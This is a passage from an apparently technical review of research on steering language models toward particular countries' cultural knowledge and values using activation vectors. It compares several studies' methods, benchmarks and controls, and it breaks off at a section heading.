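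| CulturalBench | 75.2 | 78.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 86.0 |
| Written by o1 | 55.7 | 62.4 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 78.6 |
| Names | 60.7 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 90.9 |

The names vector works about as well on the o1 and CulturalBench questions as the vectors built from all four sets. Veselovsky and colleagues conclude that localization doesn't depend on the task. In their table, the names vector does worse than the others on cities, although they describe cities as an exception where it does better.

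Transfer from names to other questions suggests that the vector contains more than a list of first names. How much more is unclear, because the gains are uneven. The best vector closes about two thirds of the gap on cities, but only about 30 percent of it on CulturalBench. A vector that only made Turkish-looking words more likely would produce this pattern. It would help the model write "Istanbul" instead of "Chicago", but help much less with a CulturalBench question about where adult children usually live, because both options consist of ordinary words.

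These scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Veselovsky and colleagues report results from the layer and strength that worked best for each country, and their tables don't include random vectors for comparison.

### A vector for "local" in general

If every country's vector contains the same instruction to answer locally, the vectors of other countries should work too. To test this, Veselovsky and colleagues averaged the vectors of four countries and applied the result to prompts in the language of the fifth. With Turkish prompts, for example, they used the average for Bangladesh, France, Russia and the United States.

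On the two-option questions, this "universal" vector increased local answers by 8.5 points on average, compared with 14.2 points for each country's own translated context vector. But a vector that made the model avoid American answers would also increase local answers whenever the alternative is American. The settings for the United States support this explanation, because the average of the other four vectors worked best there when subtracted, at a strength of −2.

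Veselovsky and colleagues recognised the problem and added questions with five options, one from each country. Random guessing gets 20 percent of these right. A model that rules out the American option and then guesses gets 25 percent right on questions about the other four countries.

| Country | No country named | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8 | 53.7 | 71.9 | 86.3 |
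| France | 23.3 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 86.0 |
| Russia | 28.6 | 56.5 | 54.2 | 91.4 |
| Turkey | 28.5 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 84.1 |
| United States | 21.9 | 37.1 | 59.6 | 84.8 |

A direction that strengthens the link between the prompt's language and the answer fits these results better than one that steers the model away from American answers. Avoiding American answers can't explain the gains for Russia and Turkey, and this time adding the vector also helped the United States. Steering doesn't work equally well for every country. Even with France's own vector, the model got only 30.8 percent right, compared with 86.0 percent when the prompt named France.

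Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't evaluate the universal vector rigorously. In the version published in July 2026, the abstract no longer mentions a vector shared by all the languages. It makes the narrower claim that individual vectors generalise across languages and tasks.

### Diversity, stereotypes and neighbouring countries

Naming the country in a prompt makes a model's open-ended answers more alike. Veselovsky and colleagues had models answer 24 prompts, such as a request for a recipe for a local dish, 30 times each, and measured how similar the answers were. In Turkish, the average similarity for Gemma-2-9B was 0.396 without the country's name, 0.434 with it and 0.411 with steering. In all five languages, steered answers were more varied than answers to prompts that named the country.

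Steering's advantage in diversity is weaker than it seems, because steering also localizes less. If some of the steered stories aren't noticeably Turkish, the set will be more varied for that reason alone. A fair comparison would weaken the explicit prompt or strengthen the steering until both methods produced equally local answers. The published abstract describes a fundamental trade-off between localization and diversity, which suggests that steering may not avoid it.

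GPT-4o also compared pairs of answers and chose the more stereotypical one, with ties allowed. In Turkish, it chose the steered answer in 10.3 percent of comparisons and the explicit one in 22.2 percent. It chose steered answers less often in every language except French, though the difference in Bengali was only about one point. When GPT-4o judged which answer was more faithful to the culture, steering did better in every language except Turkish. The difference was large for Bengali (45.6 against 18.3 percent) but within the margin of error for Russian and English. The published abstract does not include the claim about stereotypes.

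The sample answers show more clearly what the vectors contain. Veselovsky and colleagues asked the model in English for a traditional dance and for a local dish, adding a different country's vector each time.

| Vector | Dance | Dish |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Dabke, from the Levant | Muhammara, which the model calls Syrian |
| France | Cancan | Cassoulet |
| Russia | Khorovod, a Russian circle dance | Borscht, which the model calls Ukrainian |
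| Bangladesh | Bharatanatyam, from Tamil Nadu in India | Chana masala, which the model calls Bengali |
| United States | Square dance | New England clam chowder |

Both answers for Turkey come from neighbouring countries, and the dance given for Bangladesh is from southern India. Ten examples are too few to show how often this happens. But a vector that moves the model only to roughly the right part of the world would still do well on the two-option questions, because the other option is usually American.

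### English steering and local steering

A model should give the same answer in every language when asked how much of the human body is water, but not when asked which number to call in an emergency. Developers often try to make a model's activations for translations of the same sentence more similar, so that knowledge learned in English is available in other languages. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), who use these two examples in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, wanted to know whether this also makes the model answer "911" to everyone.

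They tested Gemma-3-12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They used Global MMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions on academic and professional subjects, to test knowledge that should be the same everywhere. To test local knowledge, they used BLEnD, but removed the country's name from each question so that the model had to infer the country from the language.

Training the model to align its languages raised its Global MMLU score and lowered its BLEnD score. The most effective method on Global MMLU raised the average by 2.3 points. Another method raised it by 1.9 points but lowered the BLEnD average by 3.4.

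Han and colleagues then built two steering vectors from 100 examples each:

English vector = mean(h for English questions − h for their translations)

local vector = mean(h for questions with the country − h for the same questions without it)

The first pair differs in language and the second in context, much like the two kinds of pair Veselovsky and colleagues used. The table shows average accuracy when the researchers steered the model without alignment training.

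| Steering | Global MMLU | BLEnD without country names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.86 | 47.64 |
| English vector at layer 20 | 59.14 | 47.04 |
| Local vector at layer 20 | 58.87 | 48.71 |
| Local vector at layer 28 | 59.16 | 55.27 |
| English at layer 20 and local at layer 28 | 59.39 | 55.44 |

The local vector at layer 28 had the clearest effect, a gain of 7.6 points on BLEnD. The gain ranged from 12.7 points in Korean to 2.4 in Arabic. Many countries use Arabic, but the researchers counted only Algerian answers as correct. The English vector changed the scores by less than one point. Its small gain on Global MMLU may be unrelated to English, because the local vector at layer 28 produced an equally small one.

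To explain why the two vectors can be combined, Han and colleagues measured the angle between them at each layer. The vectors lie close to the same line in shallow layers and approach a right angle in deeper ones, most closely at layer 28. The researchers conclude that this is the layer where localization steering interferes least with transfer between languages.

The angle is weaker evidence than the scores. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost always nearly at right angles, so only the overlap in the shallow layers needs an explanation. The measure also doesn't distinguish vectors that point the same way from vectors that point in opposite directions, so a local vector from a shallow layer could point towards English or directly away from it. And even if two vectors are at right angles where the researchers add them, later layers can combine their effects.

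The BLEnD scores are also weakened by overlap between the questions used to build the local vector and those used to test it. Han and colleagues drew the vector's 100 questions at random from the same pool as the test questions. BLEnD has 500 templates, while their test set has about 20,000 items per country, so many test items repeat a question used to build the vector and change only the wrong answers. One averaged vector can't store many separate answers, but it may contain what BLEnD's topics and format have in common. Veselovsky and colleagues guard against this better, because their vector was built from names and transferred to other questions.

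The best layers for steering are a little past the middle of both models, at layer 28 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B and layers 23 to 30 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. However, Yamamoto and colleagues found that the neurons most important for cultural questions in Gemma-3-12B cluster around layer 13. The two results are compatible if the model recalls facts about foods and customs early and decides later which country's answer to give, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

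Steering didn't fully undo the effects of alignment training. About 40 percent of the BLEnD questions include an option that fits the United States or the United Kingdom. With combined steering, the models chose that option up to four points less often, but even the untrained model chose it 30.2 percent of the time. Han and colleagues believe that alignment suppresses some cultural knowledge and destroys some. But failing to recover an answer with one vector doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, since a different vector or a prompt that names the country might recover it.

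### Steering with language alone

*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) tested a contrast that contains only language. SemEval is an annual competition in which research teams run their systems on shared language tests. Its 2026 task on cultural knowledge extended BLEnD to more languages and regions.

Their vectors come from FLORES, a collection of sentences translated into many languages. Using 1,000 sentences, they took the average activation for each language and subtracted the average over all other languages. They hoped that moving a model towards Persian, for example, would also give it better access to knowledge about Iran.

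Parallel text makes this unlikely to work. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) explains that an average over texts in one language mixes the language with the content of those texts. If every language has the same sentences, the average over all languages represents the shared content, and subtracting it leaves the language:

language vector = average for the language − average over all languages

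This is useful for controlling which language a model writes in. But because the Persian and Danish sentences have the same content, it also removes differences in what Persian and Danish speakers tend to write about. The only cultural information that can remain is the model's own associations between a language and a country. *Multilingual Steering by Design* finds that vectors of this kind are similar for languages in the same family, so they contain linguistic structure.

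The team submitted Qwen2.5-72B with a language vector at layer 26, answered 86.96 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and placed seventh of 17 teams. The ranking doesn't show whether steering helped, because the model also does well without it. In later comparisons with the unsteered model, the largest improvement for a single language and region was 1.5 points. The average gain for any configuration was below half a point, and accuracy fell in some regions.

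The best layer also changed with the task and the wording of the prompt. It was layer 2 or 3 for the multiple-choice questions and layer 7 or 8 for short written answers, far from the submitted layer 26. When the average effect is this small, one of many layers may score best by chance.

The language vector contains little that helps with these questions, and too little data isn't the cause of this. Vectors from 100 sentences already had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those from 1,000, so the language vector is easy to measure reliably.

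Al Ghussin and colleagues acknowledge that their method conflates language identity with culture and can't capture regional differences within a language. Mexico, Ecuador and Spain share one Spanish vector, and North and South Korea share one Korean vector. The team also gave some regions the vector of another language, using Kabyle, a Berber language, for Algerian Arabic, and Malay for Chinese in Singapore.

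The result seems to conflict with that of Veselovsky and colleagues, whose translation vector increased local answers by about seven points. The difference probably comes from the questions. BLEnD questions name the country, as in which sport men in Ireland like to watch most, and the submitted prompt also stated where the user lived. Because the country is already named, there is no explicit–implicit gap for a vector to close. A vector could help only by improving the model's knowledge of Ireland, and a vector for the Irish language is unlikely to do that.

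Al Ghussin and colleagues also steered with random vectors of the same length. These had effects close to zero, while the effects of the language vectors varied more and included some clear losses. Part of this difference arises because they averaged each random result over four draws but used a single result for each language vector. Averaging four independent results halves their typical spread, so plotting the four draws separately would be a fairer comparison.

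### Twelve languages and four African countries

The most recent of these studies, *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (Said and Shock, 2026), uses different contrasts for language and country. It examines Gemma 4 31B, a 60-layer model, in two separate experiments.

Said and Shock compared nine African languages with Danish, Finnish and Quechua. They combined 37 sentence templates with 44 cities, languages, foods and landmarks, half of them African and half Western, and had Gemini 3 Pro translate the resulting 1,628 sentences. Within each language, they subtracted the average activation for the Western sentences from the average for the African ones. This gives each language its own "Africa versus West" direction and largely cancels out the effect of the language itself.

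Said and Shock then measured the cosine between these directions. At layer 19, it averaged 0.746 between African languages and 0.345 between African and control languages. The difference was much smaller at layer 4 (0.738 against 0.700) and at layer 59 (0.821 against 0.742). They call this pattern a regional semantic hub, meaning only greater alignment on this one contrast.

Of three languages spoken in Nigeria, Yoruba and Igbo belong to the Niger-Congo family and Hausa to the Afro-Asiatic family. Yoruba and Igbo were more aligned with each other than with Hausa at 11 of the 12 layers measured, so sharing a country doesn't remove the influence of language family. At layer 19, however, the difference in alignment was only about 0.08, compared with 0.40 between the African languages and the controls.

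The evidence does not yet show that the larger difference comes from African culture. The sentences are the same in all 12 languages, so they don't reflect how each language's speakers describe Africa. Machine translation may be worse for some languages, and the model may split their words into smaller pieces. Some sentences are odd even before translation, because the same template places both Bamako and couscous in a region with a distinctive physical environment. The 36 pairs of African languages come from only nine directions, which makes the statistical tests look stronger than they are. In a second model, Aya Expanse 32B, tested with fewer languages and only Finnish as a control, the pattern was statistically significant at only two of 11 layers.

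The second experiment steers the model in English towards Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya or South Africa. For each country, Said and Shock used 200 pairs of sentences about comparable customs. One Nigerian sentence describes Yoruba men wearing the agbada, an embroidered robe, at a party, and its Western counterpart describes men in tuxedos at a black-tie event. The sentences in each pair differ in far more than the country's name, so the resulting vector represents clothes, foods and ethnic groups as well as the country.

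Said and Shock scaled each vector to length 1 and added it at layer 24 with strengths between 20 and 60. They collected five answers to each of 40 prompts that don't name a country. One prompt is an unfinished sentence about the nickname of "this country's" national football team. Without steering, the model named Australia's Socceroos. With the four vectors, it named the Super Eagles, Black Stars, Harambee Stars and Bafana Bafana, the correct team for each vector's country. With a random vector, it named England's Three Lions.

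A list of local terms and a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, were each used to identify which country an answer referred to. The main score counts an answer if either method finds the target country, and a stricter score requires both. Scores for random directions are averages over five draws.

| Country | Strength | Either method | Random directions | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 40 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
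| South Africa | 40 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Ghana | 50 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Kenya | 50 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

The listed strengths are for the main score, and the stricter score uses its own best strengths. The listed strengths gave the highest rates on these same prompts, so the rates are somewhat inflated. But every country vector beat the random directions at every strength, so the choice of strength can't explain the result.

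The random directions show that adding just any vector of this size does not make the model mention Nigeria. They are otherwise a weak control, because a random direction in 5,376 dimensions is unlikely to match anything the model uses. At strength 50, they also made about 15 percent of the answers too short or repetitive, compared with none for the country vectors. Almost any vector from a meaningful contrast would probably do better than a random one.

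The other countries' vectors are a more demanding control, and the results are less clear-cut. At strength 30, the Ghana vector produced answers about Nigeria 39.1 percent of the time and about Ghana 38.6 percent. At strength 50, it produced far more answers about Ghana than about Nigeria, but 15.0 percent were still about Nigeria. The Nigeria vector produced answers about Ghana 10.5 percent of the time.

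The contrast pairs may explain this. Every Ghanaian sentence has a Western partner, so the vector includes whatever distinguishes West Africa from the West. Suppose the first component tracks West African content in general and the second tracks Ghana in particular. If the averages are (5, 2) for Ghanaian sentences and (0, 0) for Western ones, the vector is the difference, (5, 2), and moves the model mostly towards West Africa. With Nigerian partners at (5, 0), it would be (0, 2). Scoring may add to the confusion. The list for one prompt about grilled meat counts "suya" as strictly Nigerian, although Said and Shock also accept it as a looser sign of Ghana.

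The format of the pairs also matters. When Said and Shock computed the vectors from the same sentences without placing them inside a chat request, the best rate fell from 71 to 16 percent for Ghana and from 68 to 26 percent for Kenya. A model that represents a country well may therefore still get a low steering score if the researcher extracts the vector in an unsuitable format.

Said and Shock didn't compare steering with naming the country in the prompt. They also emphasise that their two experiments are independent, so the regional pattern may be unrelated to why steering works.

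### Local references and cultural perspective

These studies mostly test whether a model produces the right local noun, such as a city, a dish or a football team. A visitor with a guidebook could supply many of these without thinking as people in the country do. Taking a cultural perspective would also affect answers that contain no local nouns.

Two results suggest that the vectors encode at least a little more than nouns. The names vector slightly improved answers to the CulturalBench questions, some of which concern family life and social customs. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked the model to invent a holiday, it proposed a "Global Story Sharing Day" without steering, and a "National Gratitude Day" in November, with family feasts and volunteer work, when they added the American vector. The steered answer includes recognisably American habits without mentioning the United States, but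 it closely resembles Thanksgiving, so the model may have started from that holiday.

Questions about advice could show whether a steering vector carries a country's customs or only details associated with the country, such as its dishes. If the vector carries NormAd's Egyptian norm about leaving food on the plate, a model steered towards Egypt should apply that norm when a user asks about table manners without naming a country. If the model recommends finishing the meal and adds that the food was probably koshari, the vector has introduced an Egyptian dish but not the custom. Researchers could build the vector from names or cities alone, so that any change in the advice couldn't come from etiquette in the contrast pairs.

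Even the right advice would not show whether the model had adopted an Egyptian perspective or only inferred that the user was in Egypt. Most of the context vectors come from prompts with "I live in" followed by a country, which state a fact about the user. A model can use this fact to give good local advice without answering as someone who shares the custom. To build a vector for the perspective itself, researchers would need pairs that keep the user's location fixed and vary whose judgement the answer expresses, such as an Egyptian host's or a Danish guest's at the same table in Cairo.

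## Whether one fixed direction is enough

A steering vector adds the same shift to the activations for every question. Steering towards a country therefore assumes that one shift can turn the model's default answers into that country's answers, whether the question is about breakfast, funerals or obeying one's parents. The country vectors in the previous section raised average scores, but an average can rise even if the shift is wrong for many questions.

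### What a single vector can reach

Suppose a model places cultures on two traits, with its default at (0, 0). The target culture is at (2, −1), and the steering vector points along (1, 1). Changing the vector's strength α can move the model only to points of the form (α, α). The closest of these to the target is (0.5, 0.5), which is √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12 away. The unsteered model is 2.24 away, so even the best strength removes only 5 percent of the distance.

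Adding a second direction, (1, −1), makes the target (2, −1) reachable, because 0.5 × (1, 1) + 1.5 × (1, −1) = (2, −1). Replacing the original vector, (1, 1), with (2, −1) would work just as well. One direction is enough to reach any single target if researchers find the right one. To reach many countries with the same small set of directions, they need at least two, for example one for each axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

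A harder case is when the shift has to vary from question to question. Suppose people in the target country defer to their parents more than the model does by default, but defer to officials less, and the model uses a single component for both kinds of deference. Questions about parents then need a shift of +2 along this component, and questions about officials need −2. If the contrast pairs contain equal numbers of each, the shifts cancel out and the steering vector contains no change in deference. Any other fixed value would improve one group of answers and worsen the other.

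The three options can be written as

one direction: h′ = h + αv

several directions: h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

a shift that depends on the question: h′ = h + v(h)

The third option can handle both kinds of deference, because v(h) can differ between a question about parents and one about officials. But it has far more parameters to fit, so with few contrast pairs it may memorise those pairs and fail on new questions.

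### When contrast pairs disagree

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often a fixed vector moves answers the wrong way. The tests cover 36 sets of two-option questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality, none of them about culture. For each set, Braun calculated a vector for Llama 2-7B-Chat from 250 contrast pairs and tried it on 500 other questions. Steering made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across the sets.

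Two measurements of the contrast pairs help predict which sets will be difficult. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. If two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the steering vector is their average, (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosines fall to 0.32, because the larger component of each difference cancels out. Sets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. Their vectors also needed fewer pairs to become stable.

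The second measurement is how well the two groups of activations separate along the line through their averages. Braun places every activation on this line and calculates

d′ = distance between the two group averages ÷ typical spread within a group

where the typical spread is the square root of the average of the two variances. In easily steered sets the groups hardly overlapped, while in difficult ones they overlapped considerably.

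Braun compared seven ways of building the prompt pairs, using different combinations of instructions, worked examples and a final answer added to the prompt. None was clearly best, and the same sets tended to be difficult with all seven. Braun concludes that a single linear shift is too simple for behaviours that models often represent non-linearly.

For culture, low agreement could simply come from mixing topics. A country's contrast pairs may cover food, funerals and first names, and each topic may have its own consistent direction. Agreement across the whole set would then be lower even if every topic were perfectly linear. Researchers could check this by comparing agreement within and across topics. If it were high within topics but low across them, a few topic vectors might work where a single country vector fails.

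### Why a failed vector does not rule out linear structure

Even when a model represents a property linearly, the difference between averages may not be the best direction for reading it. Suppose activations average (0, 0) for prompts that don't name a country and (2, 1) for prompts that do. In both groups, the two components vary independently, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.25. Along the usual steering vector, (2, 1), the averages are 0.62 standard deviations apart (d′ = 0.62), so the groups overlap heavily. Along the second component alone, d′ is 4 and they barely overlap. A researcher who looked only at the steering direction could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the property linearly.

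Braun reports that in less steerable sets, the two groups overlapped along the steering direction but were almost completely separate along directions found by two linear classifiers. This is weaker evidence of linear structure than it seems, because Braun trained the classifiers on 1,000 activations and measured separation on the same ones. Each activation has 4,096 components, and with so many more components than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the groups, even if the labels are random. Measuring separation on new activations would show whether the directions reflect a real difference between the groups.

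A vector may also fail because researchers add it at the wrong layer or strength, or because they extract it from prompts in an unsuitable format, as happened with some of Said and Shock's vectors for Ghana and Kenya.

Some properties need more than one dimension. The usual example is the days of the week, which some language models arrange roughly in a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal distances, moving from Monday to Tuesday requires a shift of about (−0.38, 0.78), but moving from Thursday to Friday requires about (0, −0.87), so no fixed vector moves every day to the next. Cultures have no obvious circular order, but the example shows that a single steering vector can fail to capture a property even when the model represents it in a simple, regular way.

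### Vectors learned by optimisation

Researchers can train a vector directly instead of averaging contrast pairs. *YaPO* compares four methods. Two calculate the vector from averages, and two learn it from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In each case, one method uses the model's ordinary activations and the other uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. The method called YaPO learns its vector and uses sparse features.

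Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and subtracting it does the opposite. YaPO adds the vector to the feature strengths, sets any negative results to zero, and converts the features back into activations. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

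YaPO sets negative values to zero, so its shift isn't completely fixed. Suppose its vector adds 1 to a feature for mint tea and subtracts 2 from a feature for American coffee. If the features have strengths (0, 3) on one question, the result is (1, 1), a change of (1, −2). If they have strengths (2, 0) on another, the result is (3, 0), a change of only (1, 0), because the coffee feature was already at zero.

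The dataset covers 15 cultural contexts in five languages. Several contexts share a language, such as Egypt and Morocco, or Portugal, Brazil and Mozambique. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions, only some of which name the country, that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly.

| Language | No steering | Dense, averaged | Sparse, averaged | Dense, learned | Sparse, learned (YaPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
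| English | 35.7 | 46.1 | 46.2 | 39.0 | 50.4 |
| Spanish | 24.8 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 29.2 | 39.3 |
| Portuguese | 24.1 | 41.0 | 39.4 | 28.9 | 41.7 |
| Arabic | 19.3 | 20.0 | 22.7 | 22.5 | 25.0 |
| Hindi | 31.0 | 50.2 | 41.6 | 32.3 | 56.8 |

YaPO has the highest average in every language, but its lead over the ordinary averaged vector is only about one point in Spanish and Portuguese. In four of the 15 contexts (the United States, Spain, Brazil and Mozambique), the averaged vector does better. Results also vary widely within a language. YaPO raised the score for Egypt from 36.1 to 50.2 percent, but the score for Morocco only from 11.6 to 13.6 percent.

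Neither sparse features nor learning alone explains the improvement. With averaged vectors, sparse features helped in Arabic but hurt in Hindi. With ordinary activations, learning the vector worked worse than averaging in every language except Arabic. The training procedure may be part of the reason. In the examples shown, the learned dense vector still had a loss above 0.3 after 600 steps, while YaPO's fell below 0.1 in under 150. YaPO also has about 65,000 adjustable values, compared with 2,304 for a dense vector in this model.

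Results differed when the model wrote its own answers, which a language model scored from 0 to 10. YaPO did best in Arabic and Hindi, but the dense learned vector did best in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In English, YaPO scored 6.39, slightly below the unsteered model's 6.55, and the averaged dense vector scored only 3.63. Steering too strongly may have contributed to that low score, since on multiple-choice questions the two averaging methods often failed at strengths above 0.5, while the learned vectors still worked at higher strengths.

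On the larger Gemma-2-9B, where the researchers tested only Arabic, YaPO's advantage disappeared. With YaPO, the model answered 25.6 percent of the mixed multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 26.5 percent with the dense learned vector, 24.9 percent with the averaged one and 24.1 percent without steering. The researchers had not tuned the strength of the two learned vectors for this model, so tuning might change the order.

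Learned vectors also depend on the answers used to train them. Google's Gemini model generated the answers in this dataset before the researchers filtered them, so a vector for Morocco may partly capture the way Gemini's answers portray Morocco. The researchers also tested each vector only on its own country's questions, so the scores don't show how well the vectors distinguish neighbouring countries. Using the Egyptian vector on Moroccan questions would test this. If it worked as well as the Moroccan one, both would mostly contain something the two countries share.

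### A country vector tested on moral dilemmas

The persona method of Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, can adjust each answer separately, and they compare it with a fixed country vector. Their questions come from MultiTP, a multilingual set of dilemmas in which a driverless car must spare one of two groups. The groups differ in one of six attributes, such as age, gender or the number of lives at stake. A country's profile consists of six numbers between 0 and 1, which record how strongly people there prefer one side on each attribute. The misalignment score is the distance between the model's profile m and the human profile p:

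misalignment = √[(m₁ − p₁)² + (m₂ − p₂)² + … + (m₆ − p₆)²]

Their own method, DISCA, doesn't change any activations. For each country, it runs the model under four persona prompts based on the World Values Survey, three for age groups and one for the whole population. It records how strongly the model prefers each option under each persona and moves the model's preference towards the average across the four personas. Later steps refine this result and pull it towards a running average of earlier decisions for the same country.

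For the steering baseline, the researchers built each country's vector from pairs of instructions, such as one to answer as someone from the country with a certain value and one to answer as someone with the opposite values. They added the vector to Microsoft's Phi-4 at layer 32 with a strength of 1.5. The table gives the average misalignment over 20 countries, where lower is better.

| Method | Misalignment |
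|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.454 |
| Prompt describing the country's average values | 0.452 |
| Fixed adjustment to the two answer scores | 0.439 |
| Steering vector | 0.430 |
| Average of eight runs with random parts of the model switched off | 0.403 |
| Average over six persona prompts | 0.364 |
| DISCA | 0.346 |

Steering reduced misalignment by about 5 percent, while DISCA reduced it by about 24 percent. Dao-Sy and colleagues say the steering result is consistent with a mismatch between one fixed direction and a target with six attributes. They acknowledge that a stronger search for the direction, with better prompts or vectors at several layers, might improve the steering result.

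That caveat matters because the baseline uses one layer and one strength. The layer it uses, 32 of Phi-4's 40, is also later than the layers that worked best in the Gemma experiments. Six attributes don't necessarily require six directions, because later layers can turn a single vector into a different change for each attribute. To support the mismatch explanation, researchers would have to show that the best single vector they can find still does worse than several vectors or a shift that depends on the question.

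The score also improves when a model becomes less certain, whether or not it knows anything about the country. Suppose 60 percent of people in a country prefer to spare the younger group, while the model chooses that option with 95 percent probability. Dividing the log-odds of the model's choice by 3 lowers its probability to about 73 percent, which reduces the error from 35 points to 13. Applying this division to all of Phi-4's answers lowered misalignment to 0.420, and dividing by 8 lowered it to 0.381. Both results are better than the country vector's, and so is the result from switching off random parts of the model, although none of these changes uses information about the country.

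Another check casts doubt on whether DISCA's own gains are specific to each country. Using two Qwen2.5 models, Dao-Sy and colleagues compared the method's answers for each country with human answers from other countries assigned at random. Misalignment was no lower with the correct countries than with the random ones. DISCA clearly gets closer to human answers on this benchmark, but its lead over steering is poor evidence that cultures need a different shift for each question.

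### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a successful vector isn't necessarily the model's own direction for a country, because many vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain this with a linear approximation. For a small shift, the change in the model's output is roughly

change in output ≈ αJv

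where J is a table of how quickly each output changes as each component of the activation changes. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ produce the same change.

In the two-trait model, suppose a benchmark records only one score, and a shift of (a, b) raises it by 2a + b. Shifts of (1, 1) and (2, −1) both raise the score by 3, because their difference, (1, −2), doesn't affect it. Yet (2, −1) reaches the target culture exactly, while (1, 1) ends up 2.24 away. A shift of (0, 3) also raises the score by 3, even though it points partly away from (2, −1), with a cosine of −0.45.

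Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with vectors for five traits, including formality, politeness and sentiment. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to each steering vector and scored the output with text classifiers. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. In a larger test with 50 random directions per trait, d was above 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

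This test is fairly easy to pass, because random directions are a weak control and a vector of length 1 hardly changes a much longer steering vector. The researchers therefore also compared the usual averaged vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. The cosines between the two kinds ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d stayed below 0.27. But two vectors can score alike because neither has much effect, so this result is convincing only where both clearly change the output compared with no steering.

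The mathematical argument is also limited, because a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and there are usually far more tokens than components in an activation. There may be no shift that leaves every score exactly unchanged, so Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on many shifts having almost no effect. The argument is stronger for cultural benchmarks, which record much less of the output. If researchers record one preference for each of 1,000 questions, and the activations have 4,000 components, small shifts along at least 3,000 independent directions leave all the recorded preferences unchanged.

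Braun's experiments support the same conclusion. The seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well, so it is risky to treat the angle between two countries' vectors as a cultural distance. If the Turkish vector is closer to the Greek one than to the Norwegian one, the similarity may come from components that don't affect the model's answers. Two vectors for Turkey built from different prompts might even be further apart than the Turkish and Greek vectors, and researchers can measure this before they compare countries.

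## Steering values instead of cultural facts

Most of the steering experiments so far targeted local facts. Values are different. A model can correctly report that most people in a country want children to learn obedience and still advise a parent there to encourage independence, and survey results don't determine whether that advice is right.

### Reporting a value and acting on it

A steering vector could change how a model describes a culture's values, and how it imitates someone from that culture, without changing the advice it gives. For example, the model can answer "How important is obedience in Vietnam?" by reporting what people there value, and "Answer as someone from Vietnam: how important is obedience?" by imitating a Vietnamese person. But if a user writes "My daughter wants to turn down the job I found for her. What should I do?", the model has to favour some value in its advice,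 even though the user hasn't mentioned obedience.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* that tests based on multiple-choice or yes/no judgments mainly show how well a model understands values, not which ones it favors. In *Following the Whispers of Values*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from what psychologists call the value-action gap, the difference between the values people state and what they do. Both teams use invented situations instead of survey questions. This makes the test more like giving advice, though a model that picks an option in a story is still only stating a choice.

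### Ten survey questions turned into dilemmas

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, try to move models along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They start from the ten survey questions behind the map, which they call markers, five for each axis:

- **Traditional to secular-rational:** the importance of God, obedience or independence in children, abortion, national pride, and respect for authority.
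- **Survival to self-expression:** security or self-expression as a priority, happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions, and trust in other people.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote dilemmas about each marker, set in families, workplaces and legal matters. For example, a question about the importance of religion becomes a dilemma in which the model must support or oppose a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The researchers kept 600 dilemmas, half for building vectors and half for testing.

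The model doesn't write an answer. The researchers read the scores z that it gives to the letters A and B as the next token, and calculate the probability of the option on the secular-rational or self-expression side:

P = e^z(that option) ÷ (e^z(that option) + e^z(other option))

They average P over the dilemmas for each marker, convert each average to the survey's scale, and combine the ten results into two map coordinates. The survey rates abortion from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, so P = 0.8 becomes 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2. This assumes that an 80 percent chance of choosing the permissive option is equivalent to a rating of 8.2.

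Dang and colleagues gave both the dilemmas and the survey to 65 people in Vietnam to check whether the two measure the same values. They report a statistically significant correlation for six of the ten markers. One of the six, trust, has a negative correlation (−0.30), so people who expressed more trust in the survey tended to choose the trusting option less often. On the survival to self-expression axis, only homosexuality has a significant correlation in the expected direction, compared with four of the five markers on the traditional to secular-rational axis. Movement along the second axis is therefore better evidence of a change in values.

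### Moving a model to a country's position

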